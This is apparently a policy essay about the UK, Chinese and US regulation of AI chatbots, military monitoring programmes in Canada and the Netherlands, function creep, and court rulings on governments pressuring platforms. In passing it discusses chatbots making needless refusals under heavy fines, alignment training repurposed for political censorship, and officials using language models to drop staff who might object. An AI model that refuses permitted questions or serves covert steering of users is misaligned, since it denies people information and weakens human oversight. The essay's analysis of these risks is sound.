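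Ofcom ran into this gap earlier in 2026, when it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok had created but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Under the proposals, companies would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine companies that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

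The proposals concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, fraud and terrorist content. The government is consulting only on how to extend the Act, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. They will use a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 that covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or assist certain serious offences, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains.

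Under this limit, a chatbot could still tell a user that the police had mishandled a riot or that ministers should resign. To ban such answers, the government would have to persuade Parliament to outlaw those opinions or widen the power.

Large fines can still make companies too cautious. Terrorist propaganda is illegal, but a student may need to know what it claims and why people believe it. A company that could be fined a tenth of its revenue may make its chatbot avoid the subject. Ofcom could reduce that risk by testing chatbots for needless refusals as well as illegal answers.

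### How China's rules differ

The Cyberspace Administration of China introduced rules on generative AI in August 2023. Ball and Hackemann report that the rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens social stability, national unity or the government's authority, or that harms the nation's image.

Companies reportedly have to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models give "safe" answers. They also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

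The Chinese rules cover more than the American and British ones. A British company can check an answer against offences that Parliament has defined. Almost any criticism of a government might threaten stability, so a Chinese company has to guess what officials will object to. GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is also vague, but the clause applies only to AI that the government buys.

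Courts' powers also differ by country. In Britain, a company can appeal against an Ofcom fine, and judges can quash ministers' regulations that go beyond what Parliament allowed. American courts can strike down laws that violate the First Amendment, and Ball and Hackemann think the amendment would probably prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models. The amendment gives users less protection against the companies themselves, since it may protect an owner's right to slant a model. Chinese courts can review particular decisions by officials, but they cannot strike down national rules for violating free speech.

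The third difference is whether anyone may offer the public a different model. An American company that rejects the federal conditions loses government business but can keep selling to everyone else. Under the British proposals, companies could offer models with any political outlook as long as they dealt with illegal content. In China, every public chatbot has to follow the political rules, and Western models are not available. In 2023, the authorities also blocked Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and training data. A Chinese user who suspects a slanted answer therefore has few lawful ways to compare it with one from a model that doesn't follow those rules.

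### The censor's toolkit

Companies in China and elsewhere control their models with techniques from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann, who work in the field, argue that it is unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit".

Alignment methods appear to work for any set of values. Training that teaches a model to refuse bomb-making instructions can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. China's lists of prompts for models to refuse are strong evidence of this.

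They also argue that better methods help censors as much as anyone. A more accurate filter blocks dissent with fewer mistakes, and a model whose restrictions are harder to bypass gives dissidents fewer ways to obtain banned information. But a government willing to block harmless material too can use keyword lists or ban foreign models. Precision would be more valuable to a democratic government acting in secret, because crude steering attracts attention, as it did with Grok.

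The next premise is that powerful people want to misuse these methods and have already begun. The evidence from China is strong, and Ball and Hackemann cite reports of similar efforts in Vietnam, Russia and Iran. Their evidence from democracies is thinner, consisting mainly of the Trump administration's pressure over diversity policies and Musk's changes to his own product.

Finally, they argue that misuse could do great damage because many people now get information from assistants made by a few companies. A survey in six countries found that weekly use of generative AI rose from 18 to 34 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Those figures indicate how many people a slanted assistant could reach, but they don't show how many would believe it.

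Ball and Hackemann want companies to open their methods to independent auditors, researchers to develop standard tests for censorship and political bias, and governments to preserve competition between models. They do not conclude that alignment research should stop, because alignment tools also prevent harm. They cite reported suicides linked to chatbots with missing or faulty safeguards, and warn that criminals and terrorists could exploit an unprotected model.

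Auditing works well for part of the problem, because system prompts, rating guidelines and lists of refused questions are written records that an auditor with access can read. But companies often keep these records private, and a government that had asked a company to steer its assistant's answers could try to block the audit. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that disclosure rules offer little protection when the state itself is the problem, so they also want tests that do not need the company's cooperation.

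Auditors also need to know what counts as misuse. Ball and Hackemann include violations of internationally recognised human rights and steering that serves a powerful few at users' expense. A ban on mentioning Tiananmen clearly qualifies. A well-meaning ministry might request a filter during a riot for answers that might "inflame community tension", and that is harder to judge. Auditors could ask the assistant several thousand questions with and without the filter, then publish how many of the blocked answers encouraged violence and how many only criticised the police.

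## How a limited programme grows into population management

A filter that a ministry requests during a riot can stay in place after the riot ends, and later block answers that have nothing to do with riots. This is function creep, the use of a power, dataset or tool for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Critics of government monitoring often predict it, and officials often dismiss this as alarmist. The best evidence comes from Canada and the Netherlands, where investigators examined military programmes that went beyond their original purpose during the Covid pandemic.

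### How expansion happens

A limited programme usually starts to expand during an emergency, which gives officials a good reason to act and an excuse to skip the usual checks. Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, for example, grew out of a temporary cell that became permanent during Covid.

The target then tends to widen from violence to opinions that might lead to it. Analysts looking for calls to burn down a hotel will find a few, and many more posts that are merely angry. Some of these will contain rumours that could inflame the next crowd, so it seems prudent to track those too. Each widening is easy to defend on its own, but the result can be a request like ICE's for a count of all negative references to the agency.

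Data collected for one purpose are cheap to reuse for another because someone has already paid to collect them. Moscow's metro introduced facial recognition for paying fares. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reports that by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. In the United States, residents' associations and businesses buy number-plate cameras from Flock Safety, and federal agencies can use informal data sharing to get around state laws that restrict their access.

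The way managers measure success can also cause a programme to expand. Nobody can count the riots that a programme prevented, so staff count posts flagged or people reached. Both numbers rise when the target widens, which makes a programme that has lost its focus look more productive.

Secrecy protects programmes that don't work, because outsiders cannot tell them from effective ones. A later government then inherits the staff, contracts and data without having to argue for them, and it may have different ideas about who is dangerous.

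### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

A warning about function creep is a slippery-slope argument, which many people treat as a fallacy. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh took such arguments seriously in 2003. As defined by Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a slippery slope exists when decision A, which you may like, materially increases the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. You therefore have to ask how good A is, how bad B is, and how much likelier A makes B. Leaving aside A's other effects, those questions amount to a rule:

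**Support A if its benefit > (increase in the probability of B) × (harm of B)**

Suppose a police team that reads public posts for calls to riot has a benefit of 10 units, and a system for tracking the government's critics would do 100 units of harm. If the team raises the chance of getting the tracking system from 20 to 25 per cent, it adds 5 units of expected harm and is worth having. If it raises the chance from 20 to 40 per cent, it adds 20 units and is not worth having. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but opponents of the team have to argue that it raises the chance of the tracking system enough to outweigh the team's benefit. It isn't enough to argue that tracking critics would be terrible, or that it might happen anyway.

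The critic also needs to explain how the first step would lead to the second. Volokh's main example is the claim that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. Registration might change people's attitudes, seem too minor to resist, give gun-control campaigners momentum, or reduce the number of gun owners who vote. He finds it more plausible that registration would help the police by showing which houses to search, and that it may give them legal grounds to search them.

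Once an agency has bought the data feeds and trained its staff for monitoring, searching for critics costs little more than searching for arsonists. Volokh describes another mechanism in *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Some people who would rather keep marijuana legal may support harsh enforcement once it is banned, because they dislike seeing a law ignored. Similarly, a government that persuades large platforms to remove a rumour may see the rumour move to smaller ones, and then face demands to cover those as well.

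Even a clear distinction, such as that between a call to riot and a complaint about the police, depends on future officials, who may not want to keep it. But Volokh also accepts that slippery-slope arguments cannot always win. Creating a police force makes a police state easier to build, and societies create police forces anyway. A first step can also make the next one less likely by energising its opponents. Because fear of a later step can block a useful first one, he recommends firm constitutional limits. People can accept a small restriction more safely if they know that courts will stop a large one. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, he urges decision-makers to consider how a proposal would change the costs of later ones.

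A warning about function creep is sound when it identifies who would take the next step, how the present measure would help them, and why existing limits would not stop them. A warning without those details may still be correct, but it is unsupported.

### The Canadian military's information campaign

On 8 April 2020, the Canadian military's joint operations command launched an "information operation" aimed at Canadians to prevent civil disobedience. Two weeks earlier, the military had announced that it was deploying 24,000 personnel to help with the pandemic. The World Socialist Web Site (2021), a partisan left-wing outlet, describes the operation as a propaganda campaign modelled on Canadian operations in Afghanistan.

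Later that month, Jonathan Vance, the head of the armed forces, verbally ordered the command to stop, but some activities continued for another six months, until he issued a written order. The *Ottawa Citizen* exposed the campaign in July 2020.

Daniel Gosselin, a retired major-general, investigated the campaign and delivered his report that December. The *Citizen* obtained his findings through an access-to-information request and published them in *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques*. The government had never asked for the campaign, and the cabinet had not authorised it. Commanders thought they didn't need approval, even though the military had already acknowledged that its doctrine for such operations was "aimed at adversaries" and had limited use at home.

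Military intelligence staff were also collecting information about the public, including data on the Black Lives Matter movement. A later compliance review found that three units had broken intelligence-gathering directives between March and July 2020. One of them, in the Toronto area, had no intelligence background. The collection was officially meant to support Operation Laser, the military's pandemic response. In Vice's *Conspiracy theorists are salivating over a Canadian military psy op report*, Carvin, a national security expert, said she could not see the logic of such collection, even to protect troops. She suggested that Canada might need a law governing military intelligence at home, and Gosselin also thought a lack of structured rules may have contributed.

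CBC News' *Military reprimanded soldiers who raised concerns about monitoring Canadians online during COVID-19* (2026) adds that the military reprimanded soldiers who had questioned an order to monitor Canadians online. So people inside the programme had noticed the problem, but objecting was bad for their careers.

Emma Briant, a propaganda researcher, wrote in *Investigations Conclude* that four investigations had finished by June 2021. The acting head of Canada's armed forces and the ministry's top civil servant admitted errors in a joint document. The investigations established who had authorised the work, or failed to, but nobody has shown that the campaign changed what Canadians thought.

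Canada's military still collects information online. In November 2026 the country's intelligence watchdog found that the military has legal authority to gather publicly available material for intelligence purposes, but that its policy does not deal adequately with the privacy risks (Bronskill, 2026, *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities*).

### The Dutch army's information centre

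The Dutch army had been planning a centre for "information manoeuvre" since 2019. It wanted to practise collecting and analysing online information, and eventually using it to influence opponents. In February 2020 an army lawyer warned that several parts of the plan needed the defence minister's approval. On 19 March, after Covid arrived, the army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) without that approval. *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), the report of the independent Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, later reconstructed the centre's history from internal documents and interviews with about forty people.

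The centre's first reports covered infections by region and intensive-care occupancy by hospital, which gave the civil authorities an overview they badly needed. In April the analysts also began to cover the wider effects of the crisis, such as arson attacks on 5G masts, pressure on food banks and young people's compliance with the rules. In June, as the first wave of infections receded, they started a separate weekly report on disinformation, which followed stories about 5G and Bill Gates. They also wrote a special report on a planned demonstration in The Hague against the Covid rules. On 24 June the head of the army's support command, which the centre belonged to, ordered it to support law enforcement as well, because the easing of the crisis had left it with spare capacity.

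The centre produced 87 reports in eight months, and its mailing list grew to 94 addresses, including those of the police and several ministries. The army judged the experiment partly by a "concept maturity level", on which the centre started at 2 and aimed for 5. The scale measures how far the army has developed a new way of working, so a high score would not have shown that the reports helped anyone.

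Army lawyers began objecting in March. Staff tried to get a legal basis by seeking formal requests for help from the national counter-terrorism coordinator, the police and the regional safety authorities, but all three attempts failed. The centre kept working in the meantime. The lawyers and policy officials with doubts were not on its mailing list, so some of them spent months discussing whether to allow work that was already under way. They found out in July, after an official at the interior ministry passed on one of the reports.

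That same month, senior defence officials discussed the *Ottawa Citizen*'s reporting on Canada and asked whether their own forces were doing anything similar. According to a memo written in reply, the Dutch military was not influencing the public at home, but the LIMC had been preparing for influence operations. The memo went only to the head of the armed forces. In August officials told the minister, Ank Bijleveld, of concerns about the centre's legal status and promised her a written explanation, but she never received one. After a meeting on 26 August, some participants believed that the centre would close and others believed that it would only shorten its mailing list. Nobody had taken formal minutes. The army removed almost all the outside recipients and kept the centre running, and in September the centre's superior officer asked to extend it for at least a year.

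The newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* exposed the centre on 15 November, after the minister had approved an interview with its commander. The ministry responded that the centre complied with the law, although senior officials knew by then that it did not. Bijleveld halted the centre's work less than two weeks later.

Onderzoekscommissie LIMC concluded that the centre's work would have been unlawful even without any personal data, because only the Dutch government may deploy the armed forces and the army had in effect deployed itself. The direct harm to privacy seems to have been limited. The centre's reports named 50 people 104 times, including politicians, researchers and participants in public debate. The inquiry found no sign that analysts had searched for individuals or kept profiles, and the ministry's own data protection officer, the Functionaris voor Gegevensbescherming Defensie (2021),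 called the personal data "bycatch". But nobody had preserved the monitoring software's records, so investigators could not establish how much data it had processed.

In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the liberal MP Salima Belhaj said that the ministry had run a military operation on Dutch soil under the guise of an experiment. In a later debate, Tweede Kamer's *LIMC* (2022), an MP from another liberal party, the VVD, replied that armies have always scouted the places they are sent to and now have to do it online too. That is true of missions abroad, but the LIMC had not been sent on a mission.

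The army abolished the centre in March 2022 and turned its staff into a team preparing a successor. Kajsa Ollongren, by then defence minister, accepted the inquiry's conclusions in Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2023) and said it was fundamentally wrong that the army had deployed itself. She still considered information-driven operations essential and ordered a study of whether soldiers could practise them in a closed simulation with invented personal data.

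The LIMC went only part of the way towards population management. It monitored the public's beliefs and developed methods for changing them, but the inquiry did not find that it had used those methods on Dutch citizens.

### Six AI systems in six countries

Two military programmes in a pandemic are a narrow sample. Sania and colleagues looked for a broader pattern across six AI systems: the American number-plate cameras, British police vans with live facial recognition, a model for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam, an Israeli military targeting system, a Chinese policing platform in Xinjiang, and the Moscow metro's payment system. They used audits, official documents and investigative journalism to trace each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. They noted any feature that supported one of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or repressing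 people before they act.

The researchers found no clear division between democracies and autocracies in these features, which they had expected to vary greatly. Both had wide sharing of data, gaps in regulation and safeguards that users ignored. American police officers, for example, must record why they search the number-plate data, but often enter reasons too vague to audit. The researchers also found that a fragmented system can be as hard to control as a centralised one. When a company, a residents' association and a police force share responsibility for the same cameras, each can leave the problem to the others.

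The study shows that AI systems in democracies can share dangerous features with those in autocracies. Its comparison deliberately ignores differences in scale and purpose, so it does not show that the systems do similar harm. It also leaves out features that restrain abuse, deferring them to later work. Courts and a free press could make the same weakness much less dangerous in Amsterdam than in Xinjiang.

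### Programmes that stopped

Amsterdam's fraud model is the only one of the six that officials are known to have formally dismantled. Tests showed that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens, and the city had data showing it performed worse than the existing process. A programme that counts only the posts it flags never produces such evidence. Sania and colleagues believe that setting clear standards before a pilot makes it easier for officials to back down without embarrassment.

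Political opposition stopped the Disinformation Governance Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security announced in April 2022. Officials described it as an internal working group with no operational powers, but they explained it badly and critics called it a "Ministry of Truth". The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it that August, after its outside advisers concluded it was unnecessary. Little work was lost, because the board had barely started and other parts of the department continued to deal with disinformation. But one of the board's stated jobs was to make sure that this existing work respected free speech and privacy, so closing it may have removed a safeguard.

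President Barack Obama created the State Department's Global Engagement Center in 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda, and later that year Congress extended its remit to propaganda by foreign states. Lawmakers approved this expansion openly and gave it an end date. Critics objected mainly to the centre's grants, including one of $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that also rated American news sites for advertisers. The State Department said the money was for work abroad. Two conservative outlets and the state of Texas sued in 2023, and the centre closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its authority.

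Closing the State Department's Global Engagement Center ended legitimate work. The centre had exposed covert Russian campaigns abroad, including one that spread health disinformation in Africa. The department moved some of the centre's functions to a smaller office, which the Trump administration closed in April 2025. Congress could have kept the foreign work and banned grants to organisations that rate domestic media. An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide whether to renew a programme, but it doesn't require them to separate the useful parts from the harmful ones.

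Most of these programmes ended because someone outside them learned enough to object and could either stop them or embarrass the people who could, and none ended because of a court ruling.

### Fewer people to refuse

Large programmes are hard to keep secret because they need many people. A total of 151 worked at the LIMC at one time or another. Suppose each member of a programme's staff has the same small chance, *q*, of reporting it to a journalist or a watchdog, and that they decide independently. With *n* staff:

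**Chance that at least one person reports it = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 78 per cent with 151 people and about 5 per cent with five. These numbers are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another and a small team may include one very stubborn person. But a government that replaces most of its analysts with software also loses most of the people who might have spoken up.

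The LIMC had already begun to move in this direction with fairly simple software. A single analyst ran its media-monitoring tool, choosing sources and search terms and getting back word clouds and sentiment scores. The analyst never saw the Facebook comments the tool processed. Staff wrongly came to believe that the tool used no personal data, and so could not object that it did.

Refusal was never a dependable check. Canadian soldiers received reprimands, and Dutch commanders did not take their lawyers' advice seriously enough. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not help much either. Sania and colleagues cite reports that Israeli analysts spent only 20 seconds checking each target that their system recommended. Still, the Dutch lawyers' objections left emails that the inquiry could later use, and having to persuade or overrule junior staff slows a programme down.

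AI also makes it harder to notice when a programme changes its target. The Dutch army's move from monitoring hospital beds to monitoring disinformation involved written orders, new reports and a second team of analysts. An official using a large language model could make the same change by rewriting one instruction, without adding staff who might ask what the change was for.

The model might refuse, but that is a weak substitute for the missing staff. In the persuasion experiments by Chen and colleagues, leading models almost never refused to argue the side they were given, and a draft American contract clause would have stopped companies from using their own policies to refuse government requests. Software can, however, record every instruction it receives, whereas the officials who met on 26 August took no minutes. Such a log could replace some of what the missing staff would have known,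 if someone outside the programme can read it and the people running the programme cannot delete it.

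## Legal limits on watching and suppressing speech

European and American law both restrict what governments may do about speech, but no court ended any of the abandoned programmes described above. Courts normally act only when someone brings a case, and people who don't know that officials asked a platform to hide their posts have no reason to bring one.

### The European test

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and a government that restricts it must pass a test with three steps, which judges apply in order. "Proportionality" here means the whole test, though lawyers sometimes use the word for the last step alone.

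The restriction first needs a basis in law. The law must be public, precise enough for people to foresee how it might affect them, and clear about the limits of officials' discretion.

The government then has to name a legitimate aim from the list in Article 10(2), which includes the prevention of disorder or crime. Governments seldom fail at this step because the list is broad and judges rarely disbelieve a stated aim. But the list doesn't mention social cohesion or community tension, so a government that relies on them has to connect them to disorder or another listed aim, such as protecting the rights of others.

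The outcome of most cases depends on the third step, which tests whether the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society". The government must show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and go no further than the aim requires.

### Handyside and the charge of pretext

The best-known statement of these principles comes from *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), in which the European Court of Human Rights declared that Article 10 protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" as well as those that people welcome. In 1971 Richard Handyside, a London publisher, was about to sell *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren with a section on sex, when police seized the copies they could find. British courts convicted him under obscenity law and had the books destroyed. The European court ruled against him by thirteen votes to one because it left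 British judges considerable room to decide what protecting children required. In later cases it has allowed governments much less room to restrict political speech, which includes criticism of the police.

Handyside also argued that the protection of morals was a pretext for silencing a small publisher whose politics some people disliked. The judges tested this claim by looking at how the authorities had treated a revised edition, which circulated freely even though it kept all the anti-authoritarian passages and put some of them in stronger terms. A government trying to suppress Handyside's politics would probably have pursued that edition too.

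The same comparison would work for government requests to platforms. If officials flag angry posts that blame ministers for a riot but ignore equally angry posts that blame the opposition, disorder is probably not their only concern. But a judge would need a list of the requests to make the comparison, and governments seldom publish one.

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments to use a permitted restriction for any purpose other than the one it was permitted for, which amounts to a ban on false reasons. This ban is hard to enforce. Since *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), when a government has both a proper purpose and a hidden one, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the hidden one was predominant. A reason that has been stretched too far is easier to challenge, because a measure can fail the necessity test even if everyone involved was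 sincere.

### A request to remove a lawful post

Suppose that during a riot an official emails a platform, asking it to remove a lawful post that accuses the police of treating white protesters more harshly than others. The official's reason is that the post is raising tension. The platform removes it.

The author would first have to show that the state had restricted the post, since the company could say it applied its own rules. The European court has said little about informal requests, so the outcome is uncertain. The author's case would be stronger if the company had decided to leave the post up and reversed that decision after the email.

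The British government would have trouble showing a legal basis for trying to have lawful posts removed. Ministers can generally do anything the law does not forbid, including send emails, which may be why a minister named no statute when an MP asked what authorised the work of NSOIT, the unit that contacted TikTok during the 2024 riots. That freedom may be enough for an ordinary letter, but the public cannot tell from it when officials may seek a post's removal, and a platform's terms of service are not law.

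Preventing disorder is a legitimate aim, so the request would pass the second step, but it would probably fail the third. The official would need evidence that this post was likely to contribute to violence. Showing that it was "raising tension" would not be sufficient, because most successful political criticism does that. The official would also need evidence that a milder response, such as publishing arrest figures, would not be enough.

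If a post gave the address of an asylum hotel while a crowd was looking for it, officials would have a strong case for hiding the post that night, even if publishing the address was legal, but a much weaker case for keeping it hidden a month later.

All this depends on the author finding out. Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 lets people bring Convention claims in British courts. They must normally do so within one year of the act they are complaining about, though judges can allow longer. NSOIT's emails of August 2024 became public about a year later, and only because an American congressional committee had subpoenaed TikTok.

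### Private messages and public posts in Europe

The European court has been more helpful to people who suspect secret surveillance. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the campaign group Big Brother Watch and others challenged Britain's bulk interception, in which the intelligence agency GCHQ collected and searched huge quantities of communications. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court's Grand Chamber held that bulk interception can be lawful, but only with safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the start and independent review afterwards.

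The British system had three defects. A minister, rather than someone independent of the government, approved the warrants. The applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for search terms tied to a particular person. The court found that the system violated the right to private life and, because it protected journalists' confidential material poorly, freedom of expression. Parliament had already replaced the law in 2016 with one that requires a judicial commissioner to approve such warrants.

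The claimants did not have to prove that anyone had read their messages. The court lets people challenge a secret surveillance law if it might affect them and their own country offers no effective remedy. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, also accepts cases from people who only suspect they are targets. No similar tribunal exists for people who suspect a ministry has complained to a platform about them.

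Those safeguards concern intercepted communications. Public posts have some protection, but it is weaker. The court held in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) that a state can interfere with private life by systematically collecting and storing public information about a person. In *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019), it ruled against Britain because a police database on extremism held records of demonstrations attended by an elderly peace campaigner with no history of violence.

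British police who covertly and repeatedly check one person's public account may need authorisation for "directed surveillance". A senior police officer can grant it without a judge's approval, and preventing disorder is one of the permitted grounds. A team that counts posts by place and subject, without investigating anyone, would not normally need authorisation. This rule suits a time when officers had to choose whom to watch. A language model can now produce a list of critics in an afternoon by processing every public post once, which may not involve watching anyone in particular.

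### Incitement in American law

The First Amendment does not list aims that justify restricting speech. An American government that wants to punish speech because it might cause disorder usually has to show that the speech falls into one of the narrow unprotected categories, the most important of which is incitement.

The modern US definition of incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally, and the film showed 12 hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. The leader said that if the government continued to suppress white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating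 violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

A message telling a crowd already outside an asylum hotel to set it alight would probably meet that definition. A post saying somebody should burn such places down one day probably would not, because the violence is not imminent. Wrongly naming the Southport attacker would not be incitement either, though a real person falsely accused might sue for defamation. British law restricts more speech, since stirring up racial hatred can be a crime even when no violence is about to happen.

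American officials therefore cannot order platforms to remove most of the posts that worried British officials in August 2024. They can still ask.

### When a request becomes coercion

In the late 1950s a Rhode Island commission began sending book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices. The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it reminded Silverstein that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. It also sent its lists to the police, and an officer usually visited Silverstein to check what he had done about them. Silverstein stopped selling the listed books, including the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*, and returned unsold copies to the publishers.

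Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice that Silverstein was free to ignore. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court rejected this as naive and held the system unconstitutional. The justices also objected that publishers received no notice or hearing before the commission listed their books, and that no judge reviewed its choices.

The Court allowed the publishers to sue even though the notices had gone only to distributors. It reasoned that a distributor who loses a few titles has too little at stake to go to court, so infringements would often go unremedied if publishers could not sue. A platform that receives a complaint about one user's post has even less at stake. But Bantam and the other publishers could prove what had happened, because unsold books came back to them and Silverstein testified that he had acted to avoid a court case. Someone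 whose post disappears from a feed seldom has evidence like that.

The court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). After a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the NRA, which campaigns for gun rights. According to the NRA, she also privately told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

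All nine justices agreed that officials may criticise a group and forcefully urge others to shun it, but may not coerce a third party into punishing or suppressing its speech. An official's conduct is coercive if someone could reasonably understand it, in context, as a threat of government action. An offer to ignore violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute. Judges consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

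By those standards, NSOIT's email about the hotel video would probably count as persuasion. It was polite and, as reported, mentioned no penalty, although the officials worked for the department responsible for Britain's online safety law. An American court would also consider how TikTok's staff understood the message.

The NRA's victory was also limited. Because the case was at an early stage, the justices had to assume the NRA's allegations were true. They left open whether Vullo was immune from paying damages, as officials are unless they broke clearly established law.

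### What Murthy v. Missouri decided

Many people expected the Supreme Court to apply these principles to social media in a case about the Biden administration. Two states and five social media users had sued officials who pressed platforms about posts on Covid and elections. One White House official, unhappy with Facebook's answers on vaccine misinformation, had written that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it". White House spokespeople had publicly raised possible changes to antitrust law and the platforms' legal immunity. Two lower courts found that some officials had probably coerced the companies.

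In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision by six votes to three, without deciding whether federal officials had coerced social media platforms into restricting posts. It ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown enough of a personal stake to seek a ban on future government pressure. To seek that ban, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to a government defendant's actions.

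To rely on past restrictions, the plaintiffs had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed a particular person's posts on it. The evidence for this was mixed. Facebook had announced stricter rules on Covid misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told the White House that a flagged post broke no rule. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest to proving a link, but officials' contacts with the platforms had dropped considerably by the time she sued in 2022.

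Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that challenging "backdoor censorship" had become much harder. That is a fair reading, because platforms have their own reasons to remove false posts, and only internal messages can show whether a removal was due to those reasons or to government pressure. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had already obtained many such messages through the courts and still failed. The justices noted that proof of a past injury would carry much more weight in a claim for damages, but American law rarely lets people claim damages from federal officials for violating their freedom of speech.

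### How the litigation ended

The case went back to the trial court in Louisiana, which in November 2024 let the plaintiffs seek more evidence that they had standing. The two sides were still arguing over how much evidence the government had to hand over when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and condemned his predecessor's contacts with platforms. Two of the original plaintiffs later withdrew to take senior jobs in the health agencies they were suing. In March 2026 the remaining plaintiffs and the government agreed to settle. The terms are in the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, which Judge Terry Doughty signed, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

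For ten years, the Surgeon General and two federal agencies, one for public health and one for cybersecurity, may not threaten social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. They also may not unilaterally direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions. They can still send companies information and say publicly that a post is wrong.

The agreement protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It does not restrain the White House or the FBI, whose contacts with platforms were central to the lawsuit. If an agency breaks the agreement, the plaintiffs must give it at least 15 business days to fix the breach. After that, the judge can only order the agency to withdraw the offending statement.

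The winners described the decree in grander terms. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* says it stops the federal government from forcing companies to censor "the American people". *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), a press release from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, says in its headline that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech, although the settlement itself is expressly not an admission about any issue of fact or law.

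In May 2026, the US Department of Justice announced a second settlement, with the journalist Alex Berenson (*Justice Department Settles Lawsuit Challenging Biden Administration's Alleged Social Media*). In both cases, the government agreed with the plaintiffs about the previous administration and settled, so no final judgment established where persuasion ends and coercion begins.

The settlements also do not restrain pressure about other people's speech. In October 2025 Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple removed it. The app's developer sued that December. He could quote Bondi's statement as evidence that the demand caused the removal, which people affected by a demand made in a private email cannot do.

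### Public posts and the American Constitution

American police usually need a warrant to read private messages, but not to read what someone has published. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, generally does not protect information that people knowingly expose to the public.

The First Amendment offers little help to people who merely know that officials are watching. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), protesters challenged an army system that gathered information about lawful political activity so that the army could prepare for riots. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue just because the system's existence discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a more specific harm. The chilling effects measured in studies of Snowden's disclosures would probably not be enough.

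The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that federal agencies keep about how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But it allows records relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity, and ICE can argue that its monitoring qualifies. The four users suing over grand jury subpoenas can point to a demand for their names as evidence of injury, but someone whose criticism ICE has only added to a daily count would find it hard to show any.

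### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) deals with part of this problem. When a platform removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the platform generally has to tell the user who posted it what it did and why. It must also disclose any use of automation and, where relevant, whether it acted on a formal notice from someone else. It has to name the sender of the notice only where strictly necessary.

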